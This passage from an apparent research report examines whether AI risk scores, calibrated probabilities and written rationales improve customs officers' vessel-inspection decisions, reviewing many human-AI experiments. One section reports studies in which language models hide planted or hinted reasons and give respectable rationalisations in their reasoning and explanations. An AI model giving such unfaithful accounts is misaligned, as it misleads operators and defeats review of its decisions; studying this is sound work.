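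In a second test, one group of officers sees past vessels with their scores and rationales, while a control group sees the same vessels and scores without the rationales. Both groups then predict how the system will score new vessels. If they do equally well, the rationales have not helped officers understand how the system behaves. However, a rationale that helps officers predict the system would also help smugglers. The harbour might therefore test a narrower skill, such as predicting whether confirmed repairs would lower a particular vessel's score by a lot or a little. Officers need to know this, and it is less useful to a smuggler planning a voyage from scratch.

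The remaining test needs a reviewer with clearance for the full explanation. She could first read only the abstract rationale and write down whether she would inspect the vessel and what would change her mind, then read the full version and answer again. If her answers differ, the rationale omits something that affects the decision, even if every sentence in it is true. She should also check whether it keeps the full version's order of importance and includes the main evidence against the advice. ODNI's rule that agencies keep both versions on file makes this review possible. Reviewers should sample some cases where the advice turned out to be wrong, because a misleading rationale does more damage in those cases.

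### Whether language models give their real reasons

A reviewer can check a rationale against the full version only if the full version is accurate. For a language model, the closest thing to a full version is often the reasoning it writes before answering, and this reasoning can leave out what drove the answer. In an example from *Thought Branches*, a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question changes how often the model picks each option, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

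Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a reason in models' private reasoning so that they would know what had caused a change in the answers. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without intervention, the models included an expected item, such as Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to avoid that item. The reason given was hatred of humans in the "extreme" version and something milder in the "plausible" version, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. They then asked the model why it had left the item out.

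| Model | Still listed the item: extreme | Still listed the item: plausible | Admitted the planted reason: extreme | Admitted the planted reason: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The planted reasons clearly affected the models' output, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned the objectionable one. They gave respectable reasons instead, such as a diversity of scientific fields. This is rationalisation in the sense used above, and an operator who saw only the respectable reason could not detect it.

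The admission rates may be too low because the researchers appear to have put the follow-up question to every response, including those that still listed the item. A model can't explain an omission it didn't make. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1 in the condition with plausible reasons. The test also planted a thought that the model then treated as its own. In a small comparison, Hao and colleagues put the instruction in the user's message instead, and the model attributed the omission to the user's request. A harbour system would mostly receive its evidence from outside, in documents and messages, so it might admit omissions more often than these figures suggest.

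Other results show that the outcome depends heavily on the set-up. *Lie to Me* reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A good tip is more like a helpful hint, so a model that behaved this way in a harbour could use the tip to reach the right answer and give the officer a rationale that never mentions outside reporting. The rate also depends on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement, which is the subject of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026).

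Von Arx and Deng, of the AI testing organisation METR, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative despite being unfaithful. A reviewer can still use it to find a misread date or a mixed-up ship name, but she can't treat the absence of a reason from the text as proof that the reason played no part.

Commercial services usually show operators a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a cheaper and less capable model typically writes these summaries, which are much shorter than the original, and one summary of a mathematical solution covered only the formatting of the answer. Nobody may have checked that a summary keeps the reasons that matter to the operator, even if it looks like an abstract rationale.

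Models can also distort the material they summarise. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) categorises 5,640 pieces of reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote before summarising other material. In one category, the reasoning follows the task but the summary departs from it. A reviewer who read only the reasoning in these cases would approve a bad summary, so she also has to compare the summary with the original documents.

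The harbour can avoid much of this by not letting the language model choose the reasons. A rule picks the categories from the recorded evidence and weights, the model turns them into a readable sentence, and a second program checks that the model hasn't added or dropped anything. If the advice itself comes from a language model, there are no such weights. The display could then use the heading "Evidence consistent with this assessment" instead of "Reasons for this assessment", since the harbour can check the evidence against its records even when it can't establish what caused the advice.

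## Do displayed probabilities improve people's decisions?

A calibrated probability and a rationale the harbour can defend may not improve its officers' decisions. Experimenters can test the effect of the probability alone by giving everyone the same advice and changing only what they are told about its uncertainty. Some of the experiments below counted correct decisions, while others recorded how often people followed the advice or how confident they felt.

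### Pilots and soldiers

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator used a neural-network aid to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. Those who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work.

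The experiment compared showing pilots the aid's average accuracy with showing them a figure for the case at hand. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in light icing and 50% of the time in heavy icing, and two-thirds of encounters are light. A pilot who knows only that it is right 80% of the time overall will trust it too little in light icing and far too much in heavy icing. Thirty pilots is a small sample, though stalls are a much better measure than a questionnaire about trust. The pilots could also see fairly soon whether their response was working, whereas a harbour officer who lets a vessel go usually never finds out whether that was the right decision.

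A combat identification aid on a soldier's weapon sends a signal to a target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found in 2009 that people relied on a simulated aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was. Neyedli and colleagues also studied aids that show their reliability. Results across the wider field conflict, however, and in some experiments operators did not trust or depend on the aid appropriately even with this information.

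### Numbers that are too high or too low

The displayed probability can itself be wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person guessed, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

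Another 126 people did the same task, but the researchers first told them whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. During ten practice photographs, they also learned whether each answer was correct.

| Average confidence shown | Took up the AI's advice, no help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Took up the AI's advice, with help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
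| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

People working alone were right about 65% of the time on these photographs. A gain of 12 points would take them to about 77%, which is better than the AI alone. When the displayed confidence was 10 points too high or too low, they lost almost half of that gain.

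Without help, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one described its confidence correctly. With help, about three-quarters did, but their final answers were hardly more accurate. People who knew that the AI was overconfident accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. They also rated its predictions as less trustworthy, although the predictions were as accurate as before. It would have been sensible to subtract 10 points from the AI's confidence, but few people seem to have adjusted it so precisely. A harbour that knows its scores are too high should therefore correct them before displaying them instead of adding a warning.

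Every group saw a percentage, so a harbour can't tell from these experiments whether showing an accurate percentage is better than showing none. Li and colleagues also defined good calibration by the average alone. A display that shows the same figure every time, like the harbour system that rates every vessel at 5%, can meet that definition, so the gain may not have come from people distinguishing strong cases from weak ones.

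### Confidence rubs off

An officer deciding whether to follow advice has to weigh the system's confidence against her own, which the system may already have influenced. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged about 80%. The participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

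During the second stage, people's average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. In the third stage, without the AI, it moved only partway back. The effect appeared whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched. It was weaker when they learned after each case whether they had been right, and in that condition no significant shift remained at the end.

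Having harbour officers record their own view before they see the score may not prevent this. The participants did so in every case, and their confidence still shifted, apparently because of what they had seen in earlier cases.

The shift changed people's confidence but not their accuracy. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 people were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. It improved calibration for the 25 people who were overconfident and more confident than the AI.

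An officer who is right 64% of the time, and knows it, should usually defer to a system that is right 80% of the time when they disagree, unless she has special information. But if her confidence has risen to 80%, the two judgements look equally good and she may stick to her own. Consistent with this, among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration rejected more correct advice and had lower final accuracy. This is only a correlation. The experiment also had no group that worked without seeing the AI's confidence, so practice or the AI's mere presence could explain part of the shift in people's confidence.

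### Calibrated and still misleading

An officer who sees a calibrated score on her screen may not make the best decisions, even if her confidence in her own judgement is accurate. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either their own confidence or the AI's rises. It proves that in some situations nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

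Suppose the harbour system examines only ships' movements, while the officer can see their condition. She is slightly more suspicious of run-down ships, and she is right to be. Among the 200 vessels the system has already picked out as doubtful, 47% of the run-down ones carry contraband, compared with 44% of the well-kept ones.

| Score on screen | Condition of the ship | Vessels | With contraband | Actual share | Best decision |
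|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Well kept | 60 | 8 | 13% | Let it pass |
| 30% | Run-down | 40 | 22 | 55% | Inspect |
| 60% | Well kept | 80 | 54 | 68% | Inspect |
| 60% | Run-down | 20 | 6 | 30% | Let it pass |

The scores are calibrated, since 30 of the 100 vessels rated 30% carry contraband and 60 of the 100 rated 60% do. But a run-down ship with odd movements has often just broken down, so the two warning signs together are less alarming than either alone. At the usual costs of 2 for an inspection and 5 for a missed shipment, the decisions in the last column have a total cost of 310 units. If an officer inspects only the vessels rated 60%, the total is 350. Also inspecting the run-down ships rated 30% reduces it to 320, the lowest she can achieve as long as more suspicion never makes her less willing to inspect.

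Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score "aligned" with a person's confidence if this kind of reversal doesn't happen. Write *A* for the AI's confidence that the vessel carries contraband, *H* for the officer's own, and *Y* = 1 if it does. The largest reversal is

max [Pr(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*, *H* = *h*) − Pr(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*′, *H* = *h*′)], over all *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′.

In the table it is 37.5 percentage points, the gap between well-kept and run-down ships rated 60%. Developers can remove reversals by calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. The officer would first enter "run-down" or "well kept", and the screen would then show 13%, 55%, 68% or 30%. This requires records of what officers thought before they saw the score, and enough known outcomes for every combination of impression and score. The screen must also make clear that the new figure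 already includes the officer's impression, or she will count it twice.

The same researchers tested the theory in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), a card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from it. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers chose which cards to reveal so that players' own confidence fitted the AI's well or badly. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those whose confidence fitted well ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

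That large difference may be partly due to the cards, because the groups had seen different cards as well as a different relationship between the two confidences. A cleaner comparison is between two groups that had the same selection of cards, one of which saw confidence values that the researchers had realigned by the method above. Realignment cut the largest reversal from 20 points to 12 and improved final guesses by about 2 points. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the player's first guess was already the best one and weak when it wasn't. This supports the theory somewhat, but a harbour would need a lot of extra data for what might be a small benefit.

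The benefit may be larger if people use a system for a long time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can make it more efficient to learn how best to combine the two confidences. This theoretical result doesn't show how quickly real officers would learn.

### A cautious display as a teacher

Officers sometimes have to judge without the system, for example during a power cut. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, tested whether people can learn to state better probabilities by watching a model's. They preregistered the experiment, which means that they recorded the design and main analyses in advance. The participants were 300 novices recruited online, who judged the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. After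 looking at 40 examples, they went through three phases:

1. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one.
2. They judged another 100 cells and, after each judgement, saw the output of a model that was right about 94% of the time.
3. They judged 180 cells with no model and no feedback. More accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

Each group of 100 people saw the same model's output in a different form. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because its developers had trained it on human probability judgements. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched the model's accuracy much better and were at most 10% or at least 90% for over four-fifths of the cells. The last group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

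The main measure was calibration error, here the part of the Brier score that penalizes miscalibration.

| What people saw in phase 2 | Their calibration error in phase 1 | Their calibration error in phase 3 | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | About the same | 3.0 points |
| Category only | 0.067 | About the same | 2.6 points |

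Only the cautious display improved people's calibration, even though its calibration error was higher than the recalibrated display's (0.036 versus 0.005). Accuracy started at about 70% and rose slightly in every group, with no credible difference between them.

The likely explanation is that the novices began far too certain. Almost half of their answers in phase 1 were at most 10% or at least 90%. To measure this, Hegeman and colleagues fitted the equation

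log-odds of a blast = α × (log-odds of the stated probability) + β.

A perfectly calibrated person has α = 1 and β = 0, and an α below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme. The group with the cautious display became much less overconfident, but its average α only rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring β, which was small, a stated 90% corresponded to a true chance of about 65% at the start and about 77% at the end.

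They do not seem to have learned which cells were difficult. If someone simply moves every answer closer to 50%, a statistical correction can recover the original answers. After such a correction, the group's judgements were only slightly more informative than in phase 1, and the other two groups had improved about as much. This analysis was exploratory, but it agrees with the accuracy results. People picked up the model's general level of certainty, as they did in the income experiment, and here that level happened to suit them better than their own.

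This result concerns learning, not decisions made with AI advice. In phase 2 people answered before seeing the model's answer, and in phase 3 there was no model, so nobody used its advice to decide about a cell. An officer who does use the advice could make worse decisions if the displayed probabilities are cautious. For example, a vessel might have a 94% probability of carrying contraband but a displayed probability of 75%. If staff shortages have raised the cost of an inspection to 4 units, the officer's threshold for inspecting is 80%, so she lets the vessel go. Letting it go costs 4.7 units on average, while inspecting it would cost 4.

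Exaggerated confidence can improve decisions made with the AI present. Hegeman and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which Vodrahalli and colleagues made an AI's advice more extreme and people's decisions became more accurate. Overconfidence did harm in the city-photograph experiments, perhaps because the effect depends on how much better the AI is than the person. If the AI is far more accurate, exaggeration may lead people to follow advice that they would have been wrong to reject. In the photograph task, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%, so following it more often could improve decisions only a little. A harbour shouldn't exaggerate its AI's confidence in either case, because its officers compare the number with a threshold that changes from day to day.

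Softened probabilities could still be useful in training. New officers might practise on old cases with softened probabilities, clearly labelled, and use the calibrated ones at work. Hegeman and colleagues likewise want users to keep access to the model's calibrated probability and to be told the purpose of any altered version. Nobody yet knows whether the lesson would help people with years of experience, or whether it would last, since the test took place in the same session as the training.

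### When a probability can help

If an officer has exactly the same information as the system, faces the consequences its designers assumed, and is worse at combining the evidence, she should follow every recommendation. Showing her a probability can't improve her decisions, and it may tempt her to overrule good advice.

The probability becomes useful if the consequences of her choices have changed, as on the morning with the sick crew, or if she knows something that isn't in the system's data, such as the condition of the ship. When she has new information, she also needs to know whether the score already reflects it, as with the engine repairs.

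A probability can also help the officer decide where to spend her time. Suppose the system identifies 100 distant vessels and gets 80 right. It is 95% confident about half of them and 65% confident about the other half, and both figures are calibrated, so the first half contains 2.5 errors on average and the second 17.5. The officer has time to check 20 vessels with a better camera that always identifies them correctly. If she picks them at random, she will correct four errors on average. If she picks them from the less certain half, she will correct seven on average. If the system showed 80% for every vessel, she could only pick at random.

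This works only if she identifies the uncertain vessels more accurately than the system does. Without the camera, she might be right about only 60% of them, because poor light and distance make them hard for her too. If she then replaced 20 of the system's answers with her own, 12 would be correct instead of 13. Before asking officers to review doubtful cases, a harbour should measure their accuracy on those cases, since their overall accuracy could be much higher.

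The probability also makes her less likely to check the 2.5 errors that the system made with 95% confidence. These look just like its correct answers, and a smuggler who learns to disguise his boat convincingly will add to them. Better calibration would not identify them, because a calibrated 95% still means one error in 20, without showing which one. To find such errors, the harbour has to use some of its checks on vessels that the system classified with high confidence.

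## Does adding a rationale improve decisions further?

A short rationale might expose some of these confident errors. If it mentions a possible transfer at sea, and the officer watched the vessel lie at anchor all night, she knows something is wrong with the advice. But a fluent rationale can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Experiments have to measure both effects, but most have tested detailed explanations rather than the abstract kind officers at a harbour would see.

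Much of the doubt about explanations goes back to two experiments that Fok and Weld (2023) summarise in *In Search of Verifiability*. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues had people predict incomes with an AI's advice. Explanations of which features mattered did not help them outperform the better of human and AI working alone. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on logic questions and on judging the sentiment of texts. People with explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Bansal's comparison is close to the harbour's question of whether a rationale helps an officer who already has a probability.

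### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

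The 370 effect sizes from these experiments look much the same with and without explanations.

| Display | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanation | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| With AI's confidence | 101 | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| Without AI's confidence | 269 | 0.66 | −0.29 |

Neither explanations nor confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give both less attention. That suggestion may go too far, because the rows compare different experiments with different tasks. Explanations could help in some kinds of task and hurt in others, leaving the average unchanged, and there were too few experiments to test for this.

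Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment from the review, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

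Haag (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, by pooling studies in which one group saw AI advice with an explanation and another saw it without one. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by *g* = 0.09 (95% CI 0.01 to 0.16). If officers' individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of about one point. Compared with no help, AI advice with an explanation had an effect of 0.52, or about five points on the same assumption.

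Even the one point may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Haag covers only feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar past cases. Their effects on accuracy did not differ significantly, so the analysis gives a harbour no reason to prefer one of them on that basis. Only some of the groups without explanations saw a confidence score, so the result does not isolate the effect of adding an explanation to a probability.

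A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), is more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone built AI agents that search for papers, read them and extract the results. By October the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than alone, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

The result is exploratory. Experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways that also affect accuracy, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, generative AI might plausibly do better, because most of the older explanations were lists of influential features, while a language model can write out an argument that the reader can follow.

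### Puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared written explanations with probabilities in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the first of three experiments, 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. After that, they saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture most affected DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles. The students knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

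| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate. Adding the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation, so it did not help them find the AI's mistakes. The experiment had 27 participants and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

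The second experiment gave ten hard puzzles to five groups of 20 students. One group worked without the AI and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four groups saw the AI's answers, which were right on six of the ten puzzles. One of these groups saw only the answers, while the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap, or a probability for each option. The four groups were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, with no significant differences between them.

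Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. Each group of 20 saw 80 wrong answers in total. People with written explanations corrected 13 of them (16.2%), while people with probabilities corrected 30 (37.5%). This gap is a reason to worry about showing rationales, but the differences in recovery across the four groups fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055).

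The groups differed in more than the display. The written explanations came with Claude's answers, while the probabilities came with DCNet's, and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would be right on six in every group. Claude's mistakes might have been harder to spot than DCNet's even without an explanation.

The third experiment was fairer because all four groups saw answers from the same model, ChatGPT-5. The students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI again got six right. Each group had 20 students, and no group worked without AI.

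| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that saw the model's explanations beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The other three groups would have done better by accepting every AI answer. The explanations made people more trusting, but also led them to correct more of the AI's mistakes. They still left over half of the mistakes uncorrected.

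The model in this experiment gave its probabilities in its reply to a prompt. Nobody had calibrated them, and they were often very high for wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence about calibrated probabilities. No group saw a probability and an explanation together, which is the display a harbour would most likely use. Cohen and colleagues also print the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery. One of the two is probably a copying mistake, although the percentages are consistent with each other.

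Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the formats with added information, even though accuracy on the law questions differed by up to 25 points.

### Why a better AI changes the result

The gain on the law questions depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *a*, a person's accuracy is

*a* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers corrected).

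With the model's explanations, people's accuracy was 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted its right answers and corrected its wrong ones at the same rates, their accuracy would have been 0.9 × 89.2% + 0.1 × 47.5%, or about 85%. That is worse than the 90% they would have got by accepting every answer, because there would have been fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to reject by accident.

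At these rates, people improve on the AI only if it is right less than about 81% of the time. They would probably reject fewer answers from an AI they knew to be better, so the real limit could be higher. But the calculation shows why a harbour can't assume a rationale will help with a strong system because it helped with a weak one. It also fits the finding from 2024 that when an AI is better than the people using it, they tend to do worse with it than it would do alone.

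### Reasons that people can check

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. Finding a path might take minutes, but tracing the highlighted one with a finger takes seconds. If it runs into a wall, the person knows that the AI made a mistake, but the maze may still have an exit, so she may have to search for one. A list of the features that influenced an answer, by contrast, shows her what the AI considered but not whether its conclusion is true.

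By this argument, it matters less whether an explanation reflects how the AI really reached its answer. A highlighted path is just as useful if the AI guessed the answer first and found the path afterwards. Rationales written by language models could therefore still be useful, even though they often leave out the real reasons.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five of these tasks, including mazes and trivia questions, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so with just the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results had been published, and someone who didn't know the results might have sorted some of them differently.

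The experiments by Cohen and colleagues only partly fit the argument. A law question has all its evidence on the page, so if the AI rejects an option because the passage never mentions costs, the reader can check the passage. The puzzles were also on the screen, but there the written explanations didn't help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a sentence about shapes back into a picture takes extra effort, so a reason may need to be easy to check as well as possible to check.

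Accuracy was 17 points lower with the expert explanations than with the language model's, which is harder to explain because both discussed each option and the same passage was available. Perhaps the model's explanations were easier to compare with the passage because it was instructed to describe the content of each option and how it relates to the argument, but nobody measured this.

### What is left when the evidence is gone

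An abstract rationale leaves out the details needed for such a check. "The route and the paperwork are unusual" is more like a list of features than a path through a maze. If Fok and Weld are right, a harbour should expect little or no gain in accuracy from it. The experiments by Cohen and colleagues can't settle the question, because all their participants could see the whole puzzle or question.

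The officer could still learn from a rationale what to check with her own sources. Suppose the system has flagged 100 vessels at a rating of 70%, so 70 carry contraband. Fifteen of the vessels really did stop for repairs, and three of those carry contraband. A phone call to a known repair firm costs 0.1 units and always reveals whether a vessel was repaired. As before, an inspection costs 2 and a missed shipment 5.

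| What the officer does | Calls | Inspections | Missed shipments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects every vessel | 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Phones about every vessel | 100 | 85 | 3 | 195 |
| Phones only if the rationale mentions movements | 40 | 85 | 3 | 189 |

Vessels with confirmed repairs have a 20% chance of carrying contraband, which is below the 40% threshold, so the officer is right to let them pass. The rationale mentions suspicious movements for 40 vessels, including all 15 with repairs. It doesn't prove anything about any vessel, but it saves her 60 calls. This reduces the cost by only 6 units, or about 3%, so even a useful rationale might have a small effect in an experiment. The rationale saves nothing if officers have no time to phone anyone.

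A harbour could test each phrase it considers showing by asking whether the officer could look, ask someone or consult a record to find out if the advice still holds. "The vessel's identity rests on its tracking signal" passes, because she can read the name on the hull. "The overall pattern is suspicious" fails and might as well be left out, because although it gives outsiders little information, it gives the officer none beyond what the probability already contains.

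### Empty and persuasive reasons

Showing a useless phrase may do harm. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which explanations increased people's trust in an AI's recommendations, and one in which trust increased regardless of the explanation's quality. They attribute part of the problem to confirmation bias, where a person who already leans towards the AI's answer takes a plausible reason as proof. Others may not read the explanation closely.

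A rationale that contains no information can look like an improvement in a trial that measures only accuracy. Suppose a system's recommendations to inspect or pass are right 80% of the time, and officers accept 70% of them, whether they are right or wrong. The officers are then right 62% of the time. If the harbour adds a sentence that sounds competent but contains no information, and officers then accept 85% of both right and wrong recommendations, their accuracy rises to 71%. But their error recovery, the share of wrong recommendations they reject, falls from 30% to 15%.

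If smugglers then learn to fool the system, so that it is right only 40% of the time, the same sentence lowers the officers' accuracy from 46% to 43%. Fok and Weld raise this concern about a group of studies in which explanations improved accuracy but people never did better than the AI alone. The AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so they could have improved as much by trusting it blindly. Blind trust could also explain some of the small average effect that Haag found.

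Real reasons can mislead too. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which feature explanations changed how people weighed the available information and sometimes made their decisions worse. An officer who keeps reading that a vessel's route is suspicious might start to neglect the condition of the ship, which the system can't observe, and this could harm decisions more than the rationale improves them.

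A harbour could test whether its officers respond to the content of a rationale by running a trial with three groups. One would see the probability alone, another the probability with the real rationale, and a third the probability with a sentence of the same length that contains no specific information, such as "The system has assessed all available data on this arrival." Some of the advice would have to be wrong, so that the harbour could compare how often officers accept right and wrong advice. If the real rationale and the empty one increase acceptance equally, for right and wrong advice alike, the harbour should show the probability alone.

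### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy for over-reliance is to have the officer record her decision before she sees the system's advice. Fok and Weld note that an explanation shown too early can anchor people to the AI's answer, so that they adjust it too little. A study cited in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls measures that make people think first "cognitive forcing functions" and concludes that they can reduce over-reliance.

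In the first puzzle experiment, people answered before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people who had rated their confidence 1 out of 5 switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and those who had rated it 5 switched 36% of the time. Switching less when confident is sensible if confident people are usually right. If they aren't, deciding first may lead them to defend a mistake and rely on the AI too little rather than too much.

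The other drawback is time. If each independent decision takes three minutes, 50 vessels a day would take two and a half hours, and a targeter with only a few seconds can't make one at all. A harbour could require independent decisions for only a random fifth of arrivals, which would take half an hour a day. Those cases would also show the harbour how well its officers decide without the system.

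### Reasons on both sides

A display could also give the best reason against the advice. Haag cites Wang and colleagues' argument that explanations can get people to look beyond their first hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from the law questions, where the language model wrote a sentence or two about every option, including those it had rejected. A reader who doubted the AI's choice could therefore read its assessment of the alternatives. But the experts' explanations also covered the alternatives and helped less, so covering them can't by itself explain the result. No group saw an explanation of only the chosen answer, which would have been the natural comparison.

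Showing reasons for and against the advice gives the officer more to read, and a reason against it may reveal to smugglers which behaviour lowers a score. If a vessel has a 95% chance of carrying contraband, giving one reason on each side can also make the case look evenly balanced. The display should therefore keep the probability next to the reasons and indicate which reason matters more. A language model required to give an objection will produce one even if there is no good one, so the software should be able to report that it has no significant evidence against the advice.

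### Splitting the cases

The harbour might do better to change who decides which cases. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions in the second puzzle experiment would have been if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top probability was more than 10 points above the next, with the person's answer used otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. The higher figure is calculated from those people's answers, and the rule was not tested with a new group.

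Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hemmer and colleagues built an image classifier that also estimated how well a person would do on each image. The classifier handled the images on which it was predicted to do better and passed the rest to people. Together, they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI divided the work, though that comparison has the same weaknesses as the one for explanations.

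The drawbacks of splitting cases between the system and officers may be too great for the organisations considered here. The system cannot decide alone where officers must verify its output by hand, as the rule for the DHS border tool requires. Splitting the cases would also leave nobody to catch the errors the system makes with high confidence. A milder version would keep the officer responsible for every vessel but give her more time and a fuller rationale for those near the threshold.

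### Explanations on request

Finally, the display could show the probability and reveal the rationale only when an officer presses a button, which would help with secrecy. If officers open ten rationales a day instead of seeing all 50, a year's display log would contain 3,650 rationales instead of 18,250.

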